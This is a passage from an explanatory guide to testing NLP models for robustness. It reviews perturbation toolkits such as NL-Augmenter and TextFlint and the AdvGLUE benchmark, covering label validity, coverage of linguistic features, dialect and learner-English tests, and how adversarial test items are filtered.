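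A third of the comparisons failed, which is a lot for edits that are supposed to keep the meaning, though the judge may have been wrong about some of them. The judge is a language model, and it can misread distorted spelling that a person would read easily, so its verdicts on such edits are doubtful. It can also be too lenient, as in one of Tran's examples, where it judged that a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" beginning "Why did the capital of France" had the same meaning. The trial used only six input texts, so the scores are better evidence that tags need checking than that any particular edit is safe. The trial also revealed two defects in the toolkit's code.

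### Reading what comes out

The reviewers of NL-Augmenter checked code and a few example pairs, but nobody checked the thousands of items that the transformations generated for the experiment and removed the bad ones. Every drop in the results therefore mixes the model's mistakes on valid items with the effect of items whose recorded answer was no longer right or whose text no longer made sense.

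A tester can read a sample of the changed items to put a limit on how much of a drop in accuracy could come from wrong labels. Suppose accuracy falls by 8.7 points on the changed items, and the tester reads 50 of them and finds that 5 now have the wrong label. A perfect model would lose about 10 points on such a test, so the drop is no evidence of weakness. If none of the 50 has a wrong label, the edit is probably fine, but the true share of wrong labels could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence, which would account for most of the drop. Reading 150 items and finding no wrong labels lowers that limit to about 2%.

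This takes little time compared with the rest of the work, perhaps half an hour for fifty short reviews. It also shows things that the tags don't record, such as whether the edit tends to change names or leaves the word that decides the answer untouched.

Before that, the tester can shorten the list of 117 transformations by filtering on declared task and language, which will remove a good part of them. For a label-preserving test, the tester would then drop any tagged as possibly changing the meaning, and should still check that those tagged "always preserved" do preserve it. Running the remaining transformations on a few hundred of the tester's own items gives each one's transformation rate, the share of items it changes. A transformation that changes only 3% is hardly worth keeping unless the dataset is huge.

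### The library since 2021

The repository is no longer very active. In April 2026, SourcePulse's tracking page, *NL-Augmenter by GEM-benchmark*, showed 788 stars, a last commit about a year earlier, and no new issues or pull requests in the previous 30 days. The instructions still invited contributions in a September 2024 copy. They require Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2023.

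For most purposes this is less of an obstacle than the broken imports in Robustness Gym. Each transformation has its own folder and list of requirements, so a tester can often copy one out and update it without installing everything else. Amazon's fmeval library reuses some of the code. Some transformations include components with their own licence terms, so it is worth checking the licence in the folder before reusing one.

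When transformations are copied, their versions drift apart. Tran, who counts NL-Augmenter among the tools closest in spirit to perturber, complains that researchers rewrite the transformations they need for each robustness study, so "typos" in two papers may be different edits. The ButterFingers arithmetic shows that even identical code can easily produce different edits. A report that uses a transformation should give the settings, random seed and transformation rate along with the performance drop.

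Researchers now tend to use one or two transformations from NL-Augmenter. For example, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses the Yoda transformation to study what happens inside language models when a familiar fact appears in unfamiliar wording. It also uses typos from another library, along with translations and negations.

They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and a set of simple statements, the AUC was at least 0.96 on the original wording. It fell as the edits made the statements less like ordinary text, as it did with the other models and datasets they tried. They trained a new probe on each kind of altered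 text, so unfamiliar wording in the probe's test data doesn't fully explain the drop. However, the analysis pools the edits, so it doesn't show how much the Yoda edit contributed.

An unnatural edit was useful for this purpose because the researchers wanted text that would rarely have appeared in the models' training data. The same unnaturalness would make the Yoda transformation less suitable for testing everyday use.

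When general transformations are applied to a new kind of text, they can cause problems that their original reviewers had no reason to look for. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests models that write code from a docstring, a short English description of what a function should do. It perturbs the docstrings with ten transformations adapted from NL-Augmenter, including random capitalization, synonym substitution and translation into German and back. Unmodified, these transformations could give poor results because docstrings contain programming keywords. For example, changing "return a string" to "return a twine" would make the instruction wrong, since "string" is the name of a data type. The paper therefore excludes keywords from the edits, which requires knowledge of the task that isn't built into a general transformation.

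## Choosing transformations for one task: TextFlint

A group at Fudan University released the TextFlint toolkit in 2021. It contains 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones, covers 12 tasks, and includes some transformations for Chinese as well as English. Gui and colleagues added the task-specific ones because they believe general edits have trouble finding a model's "core defects" on a given task. Their results largely support this, though doubtful labels probably explain part of some performance drops.

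### What a typo cannot reveal

Aspect-based sentiment analysis classifies a writer's opinion of one thing in a text, called the target. In "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", with "burgers" as the target, the label is "positive". A general transformation might turn this into "Tatsy burgers, and cripsy fries", which is still positive. A model that ignores the target and classifies the sentiment of the whole sentence can get both versions right, so the test can miss this serious fault.

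The fault appears only when the writer likes one thing and dislikes another, as in "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries". To make that edit, the code must identify the words that express the opinion of the burgers. TextFlint's format for this task records the position of these words for each target, which a general transformation doesn't need.

General edits still lower scores. For example, common misspellings reduced the average score of ten entity recognition models from 91.28 to 77.73. A tester learns from this drop that the models handle misspelled text badly, but not whether they can distinguish a person from a place.

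The table gives some of the average scores that Gui and colleagues report before and after task-specific edits. The scores are accuracy for sentiment and inference, exact match (the share of answers identical to the recorded one) for reading comprehension, and F1 for the other tasks. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers it finds.

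| Task | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect sentiment | Reverse the opinion of the target | 86.83 | 31.16 |
| Aspect sentiment | Reverse the opinion of other things | 87.78 | 67.73 |
| Aspect sentiment | Add opinions about other things | 86.83 | 66.55 |
| Entity recognition | Use names from another category | 91.06 | 44.28 |
| Entity recognition | Use longer names | 91.06 | 65.10 |
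| Entity recognition | Join sentences together | 91.07 | 89.45 |
| Reading comprehension | Add a distracting sentence | 74.63 | 28.25 |
| Reading comprehension | Move the answer within the passage | 75.31 | 74.42 |
| Inference | Change numbers | 86.00 | 50.60 |
| Chinese word segmentation | Change a person's name | 91.52 | 88.36 |

Edits written for a specific task do not always find a weak point. Moving the answer or joining sentences made almost no difference. Gui and colleagues cite the joined sentences as evidence that general transformations miss core defects, but their catalogue lists that edit as specific to entity recognition.

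The Chinese edit shows how narrow a task-specific transformation can be. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so splitting a sentence into words is a task in itself. In a sentence about waving at someone called Xiao Ming, TextFlint changes the name to Xiang Ming, because the character before the name and the first character of the new name together form the word for "towards". A reader still sees a name, but a model may split the sentence in the wrong place.

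### Reversing the opinion of the target

RevTgt is the transformation that produced the example with the terrible burgers. If the opinion contains a negation, TextFlint's code deletes it, so "not good" becomes "good". Otherwise it replaces a single opinion word with a random antonym of the same part of speech from WordNet, a database of word meanings. If it finds no antonym, or if the opinion has several words, it puts "not" in front. It then changes the nearest "and" or "but" where necessary and switches the label between "positive" and "negative".

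The transformation is supposed to change both the meaning and the label, and the test is fair only if they change together. TextFlint's code also reverses the opinion words in neutral reviews but leaves their label as "neutral". "The fries were ordinary" could become "The fries were extraordinary", and a model that correctly answered "positive" would be marked wrong. Antonyms can also miss the sense of a word. The opposites of "light" include "dark", but "The dessert was dark" isn't really a complaint. Where a negative word has no antonym, the copy may read "not awful" with the label "positive", although Ribeiro and colleagues accept "neutral" for that kind of phrase.

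Gui and colleagues ran RevTgt on 847 restaurant reviews with ten models, from simple recurrent networks to versions of BERT. The models' average accuracy fell to 31.16%, slightly worse than random guessing among three labels.

Much of that fall comes from the mix of labels, which can be worked out from an odd result later in the paper. The group retrained the models on perturbed examples to make them more robust, after which BERT scored 16.76% on the reversed reviews, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 9.57. A model that gives every review the same answer and is right 16.76% of the time gets an F1 of 28.7 for that label and zero for the other two, which averages to 9.57. On reviews with added opinions about other things, BERT's scores again match one repeated answer, this time right for 76.26% of reviews. The answer was almost certainly "positive", so about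 76% of the original labels must be positive, 17% negative and 7% neutral.

A model that always answers "positive" would therefore score about 76% on the originals and 17% after the reversal. This drop of nearly 60 points is larger than the real models' average drop of 56 points. Three of the older models scored between 17.71% and 19.30% on the reversed reviews, barely better than always answering "positive". BERT+aspect, which also receives the target as input, scored 62.59%, against 37.17% for plain BERT. Comparing each model with the always-positive score is more informative than looking at the size of its drop.

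There are also only about 59 neutral reviews, so even if the edit made all of their labels wrong, they would explain at most 7 of the 56 points.

Retraining raised the average accuracy on reversed reviews from 29.99% to 44.97%, but about 6 of those 15 points come from one model, MGAN, which went from 14.99% to 76.26%. Its retrained scores match those of a model that answers "negative" to every review. On reviews where only the opinions about other things had changed, its accuracy fell from 69.42% to 14.09%.

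### Using a name from another category

For entity recognition, the CrossCategory transformation replaces names with names from a different category. It tests whether a model infers the category from the sentence or relies on having seen the name before. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", "Baghdad" might become "Lincoln", which many readers know best as a surname. This changes the meaning of the sentence, but the official is still heading for a place, so the correct label is still "location". A model that answers "person" is relying on the name instead of the context.

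TextFlint does not check whether a sentence contains clues to a name's category. It picks the replacement at random from a list for the old name's category and gives the new name the old label. News stories often open with just a place and a date. If the location list contained a company name, "BAGHDAD 1996-08-22" could become "SIEMENS 1996-08-22" with the label "location", which a reader could not infer from the text.

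All ten models had F1 scores between 41.33 and 47.19. When the new names were merely unfamiliar, the same models ranged from 43.55 to 73.45. The narrower range may mean that a recurrent network from 2016 and BERT depend on remembered names to the same degree, or that the text leaves so many labels undetermined that no model could score much higher. The published scores fit either explanation, and reading fifty of the perturbed sentences would probably show which is right.

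### Changing the word and keeping its part of speech

Part-of-speech tagging means marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For this task, Gui and colleagues change "There is an apple on the desk" to "There is an imponderable on the desk". "Imponderable" can be a noun or an adjective, so a model can't rely only on the word's usual tag to label it correctly.

TextFlint's SwapMultiPOS replaces words with ones picked at random from all the words in WordNet that can take the chosen part of speech and at least one other, regardless of meaning. The result is often nonsense, which would make it unsuitable for testing sentiment analysis. The labels for part-of-speech tagging are still correct, because a word between "an" and "on the desk", for example, has to be a noun.

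The same edit can produce less reliable labels for adjectives than for nouns. If "a red car" became "a gold car", the label would still be "adjective", but tagging "gold" as a noun would also be defensible, since English lets one noun modify another.

### From configuration file to report

A tester gives TextFlint a data file in a fixed layout and a configuration file that names the task and the transformations. The paper's example configuration, for a small sentiment model, specifies simulated scanning errors, such as "l1ke" for "like", with a frequency setting of 0.3, and a chain of transformations that inserts adverbs and then swaps names. Without instructions, TextFlint applies every single transformation it has for the task. To get a report or run an attack, the tester must also wrap the model in a small piece of Python code.

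In the same file, users can request subpopulations, such as the longest or shortest 20% of texts, or any of 16 attack recipes built on TextAttack. The attacks need prediction scores, so they don't work with a service that returns only text.

TextFlint can then check each perturbed text with five automatic measures:

- perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to GPT-2, a language model from 2019
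- the share of words that the edit replaced
- edit distance, the number of small changes that separate the two texts
- similarity of meaning, as estimated by a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder
- BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the word sequences two texts share.

According to the project's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, this step filters out unacceptable samples. But the default list of checks in TextFlint's generator code for entity recognition is empty, so testers apparently have to request them.

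None of the five measures uses the label. "Tatsy burgers, and cripsy fries" and "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" each differ from the original in two of its five words, so the share of replaced words is 40% for both, although only the second changes the correct label. A strict threshold on similarity of meaning, the most tempting measure to filter by, could remove good reversals, whose meaning is supposed to change. It could also remove most of SwapMultiPOS's output. A tester therefore needs different checks for different transformations.

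The report, in PDF or LaTeX, charts the model's score on each edit, grouped by branch of linguistics. For BERT on entity recognition, scanning errors, keyboard typos and misspellings caused much of the drop in score, and Gui and colleagues suggest running a spelling corrector before the model.

TextFlint's 80 transformations can be combined in thousands of ways. In entity recognition, unfamiliar names lowered the average F1 by 26.7 points and misspellings by 13.6, while both together lowered it by 32.2. In natural language inference, changed numbers lowered scores by 35.4 points and synonyms by 6.5, while both together lowered them by 37.7. In each task, the combined drop is smaller than the sum of the separate drops, as one would expect if models fail on some of the same items under either edit.

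Gui and colleagues point to an exception, an entity recognition model called TENER, whose combined drop of 45.56 points is larger than the sum of its separate drops, 20.18 and 11.03. The 20.18 seems to be a copying error, because it comes from scores that the main results list for another model, Pooled-Flair. The main results show a drop of 35.68 points for TENER, which brings the sum to 46.71, so TENER is not an exception. Combining edits makes a test harder but also makes it less clear which edit caused a failure, so it is sensible to run each edit separately first.

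Some results also need a comparison that the paper lacks. When the group replaced the names in texts with female names, accuracy fell by about 10 points in inference and in coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person). They suggest that female names are missing from the training data. But the paper reports no equivalent test with male names, and swapping one name for another of the same kind also hurt the inference models, so the drop might have nothing to do with gender.

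Gui and colleagues tested 95 models on 6,903 perturbed datasets made from 24 well-known ones, in more than 67,000 evaluations. The first version of their paper concluded that most of the models were "almost unusable in real scenarios". The published version says only that their robustness needs to be improved, which is about as much as the evidence supports. The drops in performance don't predict how often a model will fail in use, because customers don't rewrite their reviews with random antonyms.

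### What the human raters could and could not see

Gui and colleagues also paid people to rate the perturbed texts. For each transformation in each task, they randomly drew 100 pairs of original and altered texts. Three native speakers, recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, scored the texts from 1 to 5 for grammaticality and for plausibility, meaning whether a text makes sense and reads as if a native speaker wrote it. The published paper gives the total as 100,000 texts.

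Average grammaticality fell only slightly, from 3.947 to 3.825, and average plausibility from 3.847 to 3.792. Scanning errors in the aspect sentiment reviews caused the largest fall in grammaticality, 1.03 points. The paper gives 0.48 as the largest fall in plausibility, but its results for joined sentences show a fall of 0.60, from 4.14 to 3.54. Part of that fall may be noise, because the researchers drew new texts for each transformation, and the unaltered entity recognition texts scored anywhere from 3.48 to 4.14.

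The raters scored the texts but did not filter them, and they did not judge the labels. "The fries were extraordinary" deserves high marks on both scales whether its recorded label is "positive" or "neutral".

In the entity recognition results, plausibility ratings can be a poor guide to whether the labels are still correct. Joining sentences lowered plausibility more than any other edit rated for that task, but the labels are safe because a person's name is still a person's name when another sentence follows. CrossCategory barely changed plausibility, from 3.48 to 3.44, but its labels may be wrong.

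As with NL-Augmenter's edits, a wrong label counts as a mistake by the model. Gui and colleagues found this problem in unaltered text. Google's commercial service scored an F1 of only 59.14 on the original news sentences, and Amazon's scored 69.68, so the group examined 100 errors by hand. Google often lost points because it followed a different convention, marking a name inside a longer name, such as a city in a university's name, where the dataset labels only the longer one.

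Reading the failures is a practical remedy, because a wrong label lowers a model's score only on items where the model seems to have failed. The tool in *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* (2023) flags a suspected error when a system treats similar names differently in the same context. People checked 784 of the flagged errors and confirmed 702, so about one in ten was a false alarm. That rate can't be applied to CrossCategory, but the study shows that such checks are feasible and change the results.

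### Upkeep and recent use

TextFlint looks dormant. Ecosyste.ms recorded 643 stars and six open issues in March 2025, but the code had last changed in September 2022. Under its GPL licence, anyone who distributes software containing the code must release that software on the same terms, so a company may prefer to write its own version of a transformation instead of copying it. Dynaboard, a platform for comparing models, used TextFlint's perturbations in 2021. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) cites the toolkit but may not have used it.

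The argument for task-specific tests has held up better than the software. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applied 14 kinds of general perturbation to current models, and every model had a robustness score above 92% on the labeled datasets. Scores that high leave little room to tell models apart, and the tests don't show how the same models would do on reversed opinions or misleading names.

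*FLUKE* (2025) instead applies one set of small linguistic changes to six tasks. The effect of a change still depended heavily on the task, and some changes that mattered for one task were irrelevant to another. Large language models were more robust overall than the smaller fine-tuned models, but still brittle. The differences between tasks suggest that a tester can start with a common list of edits, if they then use the results for each task to decide which to keep.

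FLUKE also avoids some of the labour of a toolkit like TextFlint. TextFlint's RevTgt works only on data with the opinion words already marked, which most testers don't have. FLUKE used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to make the changes, and people then checked the results by hand.

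## Checking which features of language the suites cover

After choosing transformations, a tester still needs to know which features of language they miss. A model can handle dozens of word swaps and still misread a message from someone who drops verb endings. The suites sort their edits by level of language, from single letters upwards, so counting the edits at each level gives a rough answer. The count is only approximate because some edits cover less than their labels suggest.

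### The counts

Each column below counts something different, so figures can be compared within a column but not between columns. The NL-Augmenter column counts the tags for linguistic level in its results. The TextFlint column counts the edits that Gui and colleagues describe in their paper, with a pair such as "repeat or delete" counted once. The AdvGLUE column counts test items.

| Level | NL-Augmenter (tags) | TextFlint (edits) | AdvGLUE (items) |
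|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 6 | 5 | 933 |
| Word form | 3 | 7 | No category |
| Word choice | 44 lexical, 3 semantic | 5 | 1,251 |
| Syntax | 3 | 13 | 672 |
| Word order | 2 | Under syntax | Under syntax |
| Discourse | No row | No heading | No category |
| Pragmatics | No such tag | 11 | No category |
| Dialect | No such tag | No heading | No category |
| Mixed or unsorted | 25 multiple, 2 other or unclear | 3 | 362 combined, 1,013 distraction, 747 human-crafted |
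| Languages | Up to 100 for some edits | English and Chinese | English |

Robustness Gym has no column because it takes its transformations from other libraries. HELM and PromptBench use much shorter lists, which later sections describe.

The printed total for NL-Augmenter is 92 tags, but the rows add up to 88. Contributors could also choose the tags "discourse" and "style", which have no rows. The counts of transformations that contributors ran do add up to their printed total, so the four missing tags probably belong to transformations with no scores to report. Even if all four were discourse or style tags, word choice tags would outnumber them eleven to one.

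### What the tags miss in NL-Augmenter

The tags understate the library's range. The 117 descriptions include a transformation that replaces linking words, one that shuffles sentences, and one that rewrites text in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or Twitter. At least 16 change letters, case or spacing, but only 6 have the character tag. Some of this mismatch probably comes from inconsistent tagging. In their guidelines for contributors, Dhole and colleagues give the keyboard-typo example the keyword "morphological", although such typos have nothing to do with how words are built. Inconsistent tagging also makes the library's average drops by linguistic level less reliable.

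But the descriptions also show that an edit can be classed under a level of language without testing it. The transformation for linking words is supposed to replace one with another that has the same function. In the paper's example, "has plunged 13% since July" becomes "has plunged 13% inasmuch as July". The original "since" introduces a date and doesn't link two statements, so the edit only breaks the sentence.

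Sentence shuffling is better designed, because the code first replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, so that a sentence starting with "She" still makes sense at the top of a paragraph. Dhole and colleagues warn that this may not be enough when a sentence leaves words out or when the text tells a story. For example, "He took the medicine. He fell ill." means something different if the sentences are swapped.

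None of the 117 transformations reproduces the grammar of a dialect. One uses a word list to switch between British and American English. Another changes word endings at random, turning "served as 33rd Premier" into "serve as 33rd Premiers". The result looks a little like a learner's English, but learners make some mistakes far more often than others.

The library covers many languages, but most of them thinly. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, works for 100 languages. The library also has keyboard typos for nine Indian languages, a gender swap for Spanish and a change of verb tense for French. For a language that has only back-translation, it can effectively do no more than paraphrase.

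### Typos as morphology, punctuation as pragmatics

Gui and colleagues group TextFlint's edits under headings from linguistics, but they use these headings loosely. Morphology is the study of how words are built, yet 5 of the 12 edits under that heading imitate misspellings, typing slips or scanning errors.

Most of the 13 edits listed under syntax replace one name or word with another. Gui and colleagues classify them as syntax because the new word belongs to the same grammatical category as the old one. But these edits keep the sentence structure fixed, so they can't test whether a model handles a different structure. Only about four of the 13 add, remove or move parts of the sentence, for example by inserting the clause "who was born in China" after a subject.

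TextFlint groups 11 edits under "pragmatics", the study of how context affects meaning. For example, Gui and colleagues note that "It's cold in here" can be a request to close the windows. They base most of these edits on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, which hold that people communicate well by saying as much as necessary, telling the truth, staying relevant and speaking clearly. People often break these maxims and listeners still work out what they mean, so TextFlint breaks them too. Random insertion adds irrelevant sentences, extra punctuation makes the text less clear, and a plot summary in a film review gives more detail than necessary.

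The paper's comparison with irrelevance in human conversation doesn't hold up. In its example, one researcher criticises a paper and another replies that it's a lovely day, because the paper's author is standing right behind the first researcher. The listener has to work out from the situation that the reply is a warning. A stray web link in a film review has no hidden meaning, so a model passes the test by ignoring it. These edits are a useful test of whether a model can ignore irrelevant text, but a model could pass all of them and still miss what a speaker implies, for example by treating "It's cold in here" as a remark about the weather.

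A test of meaning in context would keep a sentence fixed and change the text before it. For example, "The popcorn was good" is a negative review of the film in reply to "How was the film?" but a positive review of the snack bar in reply to "How was the snack bar?" Changing the question would be a label-changing perturbation of the context. None of the edits described for the three suites works this way.

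Wang and colleagues divide AdvGLUE's 4,978 test items into 2,546 at word level, 1,685 at sentence level and 747 human-crafted. The sentence-level group tests sentence structure less than its size suggests, because 1,013 of its items are distractions, such as random links and user names, or "and true is true" at the end of a sentence. Only 672 items, or 13.5% of the benchmark, come from methods that work on syntax. The human-crafted items are more varied and include 303 on negation and the order of events, and 194 on reasoning with numbers.

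### Why small edits dominate

Dhole and colleagues discouraged contributors to NL-Augmenter from adding heavy software for a few lines of code, and preferred edits that are accurate over ones that apply widely. Both requests are sensible for a shared library, but they favour small changes to single words, such as typos, which need only a keyboard map, and synonym swaps, which need a dictionary. Of the transformations whose method is on record, 66 follow hand-written rules, 19 use a trained model and 6 do both.

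Small edits also make labels easier to check. A reader can tell at a glance whether a film review with one new word is still positive, but has to reread a ten-page contract after an edit that reorders it. Most of NL-Augmenter's transformations work on one sentence at a time. For longer texts, TextFlint and NL-Augmenter offer little beyond shuffling, repeating, deleting or adding sentences.

Grammar is harder to imitate because the code has to analyse the sentence first, and someone has to know the rules of the dialect. Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024) imitated the grammar of everyday spoken German in *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*. For English, they could use 118 existing rules for African American English from Multi-VALUE, a system that draws on an atlas of 235 grammatical features in 75 varieties of English. German had no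 such atlas, so they went through more than thirty linguistic works and wrote 18 rules. One rule puts an article before a person's name ("der Franz Kafka"), and another puts the surname first. The code uses software to tag and parse each sentence, and other tools to inflect nouns and verbs.

### What dialect grammar does to a model

Artemova and colleagues applied the rules to commands for voice assistants and booking systems. The models had to recognise what the user wanted (the intent) and mark details such as a song title or a destination (the slots). The group trained six models on English commands and tested them on four German datasets. The table shows the average drop in points.

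| Test | One rule at a time | All rules together |
|---|---|---|
| German, intent accuracy | 0.33 | 4.62 |
| German, slot F1 | 2.79 | 21.60 |
| African American English, intent accuracy | 0.10 | 2.48 |
| African American English, slot F1 | 9.87 | 49.37 |

People who speak a dialect use many of its features at once, so testing the German rules one at a time could make dialect grammar seem to matter very little. Applying all 18 rules together combines too many features, because the rules come from different regions, and Artemova and colleagues say that the result doesn't match any particular dialect. The drop for a real speaker is probably somewhere between the drops in these two tests.

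When the group trained the models on German commands, on the three datasets that allowed this, applying all the rules lowered slot F1 by only 6.27 points. So a good part of the 21.60-point drop reflects the lack of labelled German in the models' training.

The rules for discourse and word order hurt slot filling the most. For example, after the surname rule changed "Angela Merkel" to "Merkel Angela", models often marked two people. NL-Augmenter has only two tags at this level. The small drop in intent detection makes sense, because a word like "play" is enough to identify the intent however the rest of the sentence is built.

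Dialect edits also need raters who know the dialect. Two native speakers rated 200 of the altered sentences for fluency from 1 to 5. For one rule, which changes "kommen will" (wants to come) to "will kommen", one speaker's ratings averaged 1 and the other's averaged 5. The construction is regional, and the speaker who gave the low ratings had not known it. Raters from a general crowd-work site would probably reject many correct dialect sentences for the same reason.

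### Why one level can't stand in for another

The gaps in the table matter more because models don't handle all kinds of unusual text in the same way. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, found large differences between the levels. They altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways, trained BERT further on the altered text, and then tested whether it could fill in a hidden word. The accuracies below are percentages for three of the nine edits.

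| Edit | 264 training sentences | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap similar consonants ("boots" to "poodz") | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Swap prefixes and suffixes ("nonsense" to "absense") | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Replace words with their opposites ("nice" to "nasty") | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

Most of the improvement on new spellings came early, and the last tenfold increase in data added only 3.5 points. The same increase added 21.2 points for new word parts and 10.5 for new meanings. Srivastava and Chiang attribute this to misspelled words breaking into several tokens, so that BERT has to learn that "co", "fe" and "e" together mean the same as "coffee". A word with a new meaning is often still a familiar token.

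The experiment tested only BERT and its multilingual version, and some of the nine edits are deliberately extreme, such as a cipher that moves every letter one place along the alphabet. The models also seem to have received credit only for producing the altered word, which is harder than understanding it. So the study doesn't show how badly a current model would do on misspelled questions, but it does suggest that spelling and vocabulary cause different problems, and that a good score on 44 kinds of word change is weak evidence about spelling.

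### Dialects, learners and other languages since 2025

Large language models have made grammatical edits much easier. *Trans-EnV* (2025) uses them to rewrite six question-answering benchmarks into 38 varieties of English, made up of 18 dialects and 20 varieties used by people with other first languages. In most cases the rewriting changed more than 80% of the items. Three human annotators checked the output of six models and judged over 90% of it valid for every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. These rewrites are far better than random word endings, though it is still worth reading a sample.

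*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) applied Trans-EnV's learner English to six benchmarks, with and without added typos, and ran them on four models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It concludes that testing learner English and typos separately is not enough to describe how models handle realistic input from non-native speakers. The German results also suggest this.

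The suites still cover learner errors only partially. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) inserts four types of error and notes that real learners make many more. Learners also misspell in ways that depend on their first language. For *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), researchers asked a language model to imitate such misspellings. For a Polish speaker it wrote "Translejt de following lajn from English tu Chinese", which a keyboard-typo generator would not produce. The researchers also generated ten versions of each prompt with learners' phrasing and discarded the implausible ones by hand.

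*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote three question sets into six varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. It measures the effect of a variety's obligatory grammar rules separately from the effect of all its rules. HELM's dialect test only swaps words. Ready-made dialect benchmarks are scarce. According to *DiaLLM* (2026), BESSTIE is the only existing English dialect benchmark with specific tests for all three of British, Indian and Australian English, and those tests cover only sentiment and sarcasm.

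Researchers testing languages other than English often have to start with features of the language itself. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates typos from the keyboard layouts of different languages, because most earlier work on typos was about English. These typos resemble human ones more than random changes do, and the two affect models differently. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) compares models' answers to questions with the same meaning in different Vietnamese dialects. The paper also describes M-MD3, one of the few tests of conversation, which uses real dialogues in American and Indian English. Models did consistently worse on the Indian English dialogues.

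It is still partly unclear whether artificial edits are a fair substitute for real dialect. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) compared the two in German, Italian and Arabic and found that artificial edits broadly reproduce how dialect text splits into tokens. That is encouraging, but a model can still make different mistakes on two texts that split in similar ways.

### Writing a coverage list

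Before choosing a suite, a tester can list the features of language that real users produce and then look for edits that match. Suppose a housing association wants to test an assistant that sorts tenants' repair requests. The tester reads 100 real messages and notes everything that differs from the tidy sentences in the test data. A hundred is a reasonable start, because a feature that occurs in 3% of messages has about a 95% chance of turning up at least once. The list might look like this, with invented figures:

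| Feature | Example | Messages | Nearest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | "boilr not working" | 38 | ButterFingers, with the typo rate set to match |
| Request spread over several messages | "its the boiler again", after an earlier message | 26 | None |
| Learner grammar | "Yesterday man come but not fix" | 21 | Learner varieties in *Trans-EnV* |
| Dialect grammar | "It don't work no more" | 8 | Multi-VALUE, using only the rules seen in the messages |
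| Hints | "The baby's room is freezing" | 5 | None |

The tester should rank the rows by how serious a mistake would be as well as by frequency. Hints are the rarest feature in this list, but missing one could leave a baby in a cold room.

Severity matters too, since an edit can match a feature and still be much too mild. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how non-native English affects what users get from language models, rates vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) from 1 to 4. For grammar, a 3 means that errors rarely block understanding, and a 1 means that communication often breaks down. A tester can use this scale to rate the real messages and a sample of the perturbed ones. If the real messages average 2 for grammar and the perturbed ones 3, the test is too easy. Someone who knows the dialect or the learners' first language should do the rating,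 for the reason the German raters showed.

For the rows with no matching edit, the tester can write 30 or 40 items by hand, starting from real messages with the personal details removed. If there's no time, the published results should still list those rows as untested, so that nobody takes a good score on typos as a sign that the assistant understands hints.

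## Removing invalid test items: AdvGLUE

Robustness Gym, NL-Augmenter and TextFlint leave wrongly labelled items in the test. Wang and colleagues tried to remove such items when they built AdvGLUE, along with items whose answer careful readers couldn't agree on, and they published how many they discarded at each step. Their main finding is that around 90% of the items that attack programs generate are invalid. The breakdown in their appendix doesn't support that figure, because more than half of the items failed a check unrelated to validity.

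### From GLUE sentences to candidate items

AdvGLUE covers five GLUE tasks: SST-2 (sentiment), QQP (duplicate questions), MNLI (inference), RTE (a smaller inference set with only two labels) and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). Wang and colleagues started from GLUE's development sets, the labelled items that researchers use to check a model before its final test. They took all 872 SST-2 sentences and all 277 RTE pairs, and sampled 1,000 items from each of the three larger tasks.

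They then applied 14 methods, not all of them attacks in the strict sense.

| Group | Methods | What they do | Filtered afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | Make typos, or replace words with near-synonyms, with BERT's guesses or from a dictionary; CompAttack combines several of these | Yes |
| Syntactic | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | Paraphrase or restructure the sentence | Yes |
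| Distraction | StressTest, CheckList | Add "and true is true", or random links and user names | No |
| Human-crafted | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | Supply items from templates or from people trying to fool a model | No |

AdvGLUE's *The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2)* page includes a review saying that the force of a film "seems to bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". The typo attack changed "bubble" to "bybble", and the surrogate models' predictions changed from "positive" to "negative". In another review, which called an idea "far less funny than the original", BERT-ATTACK changed "less" to "smaller".

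Wang and colleagues ran the attacks against their three surrogates, BERT, RoBERTa and the RoBERTa ensemble, after training them on GLUE.

### Two automatic checks

Wang and colleagues discarded any item that fooled one surrogate model unless it also fooled the other two. They wanted items that expose weaknesses many models share, and this transfer check removes items that exploit a quirk of one model.

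The next check is for fidelity, or how close the item stays to its original. For word-level attacks, Wang and colleagues discarded items with more than 15% of the words changed. The "bybble" review has 18 words, so two could be changed (11.1%) but not three (16.7%). Changing one word in a six-word review also exceeds the limit, so AdvGLUE's word-level edits can't include reviews of six words or fewer.

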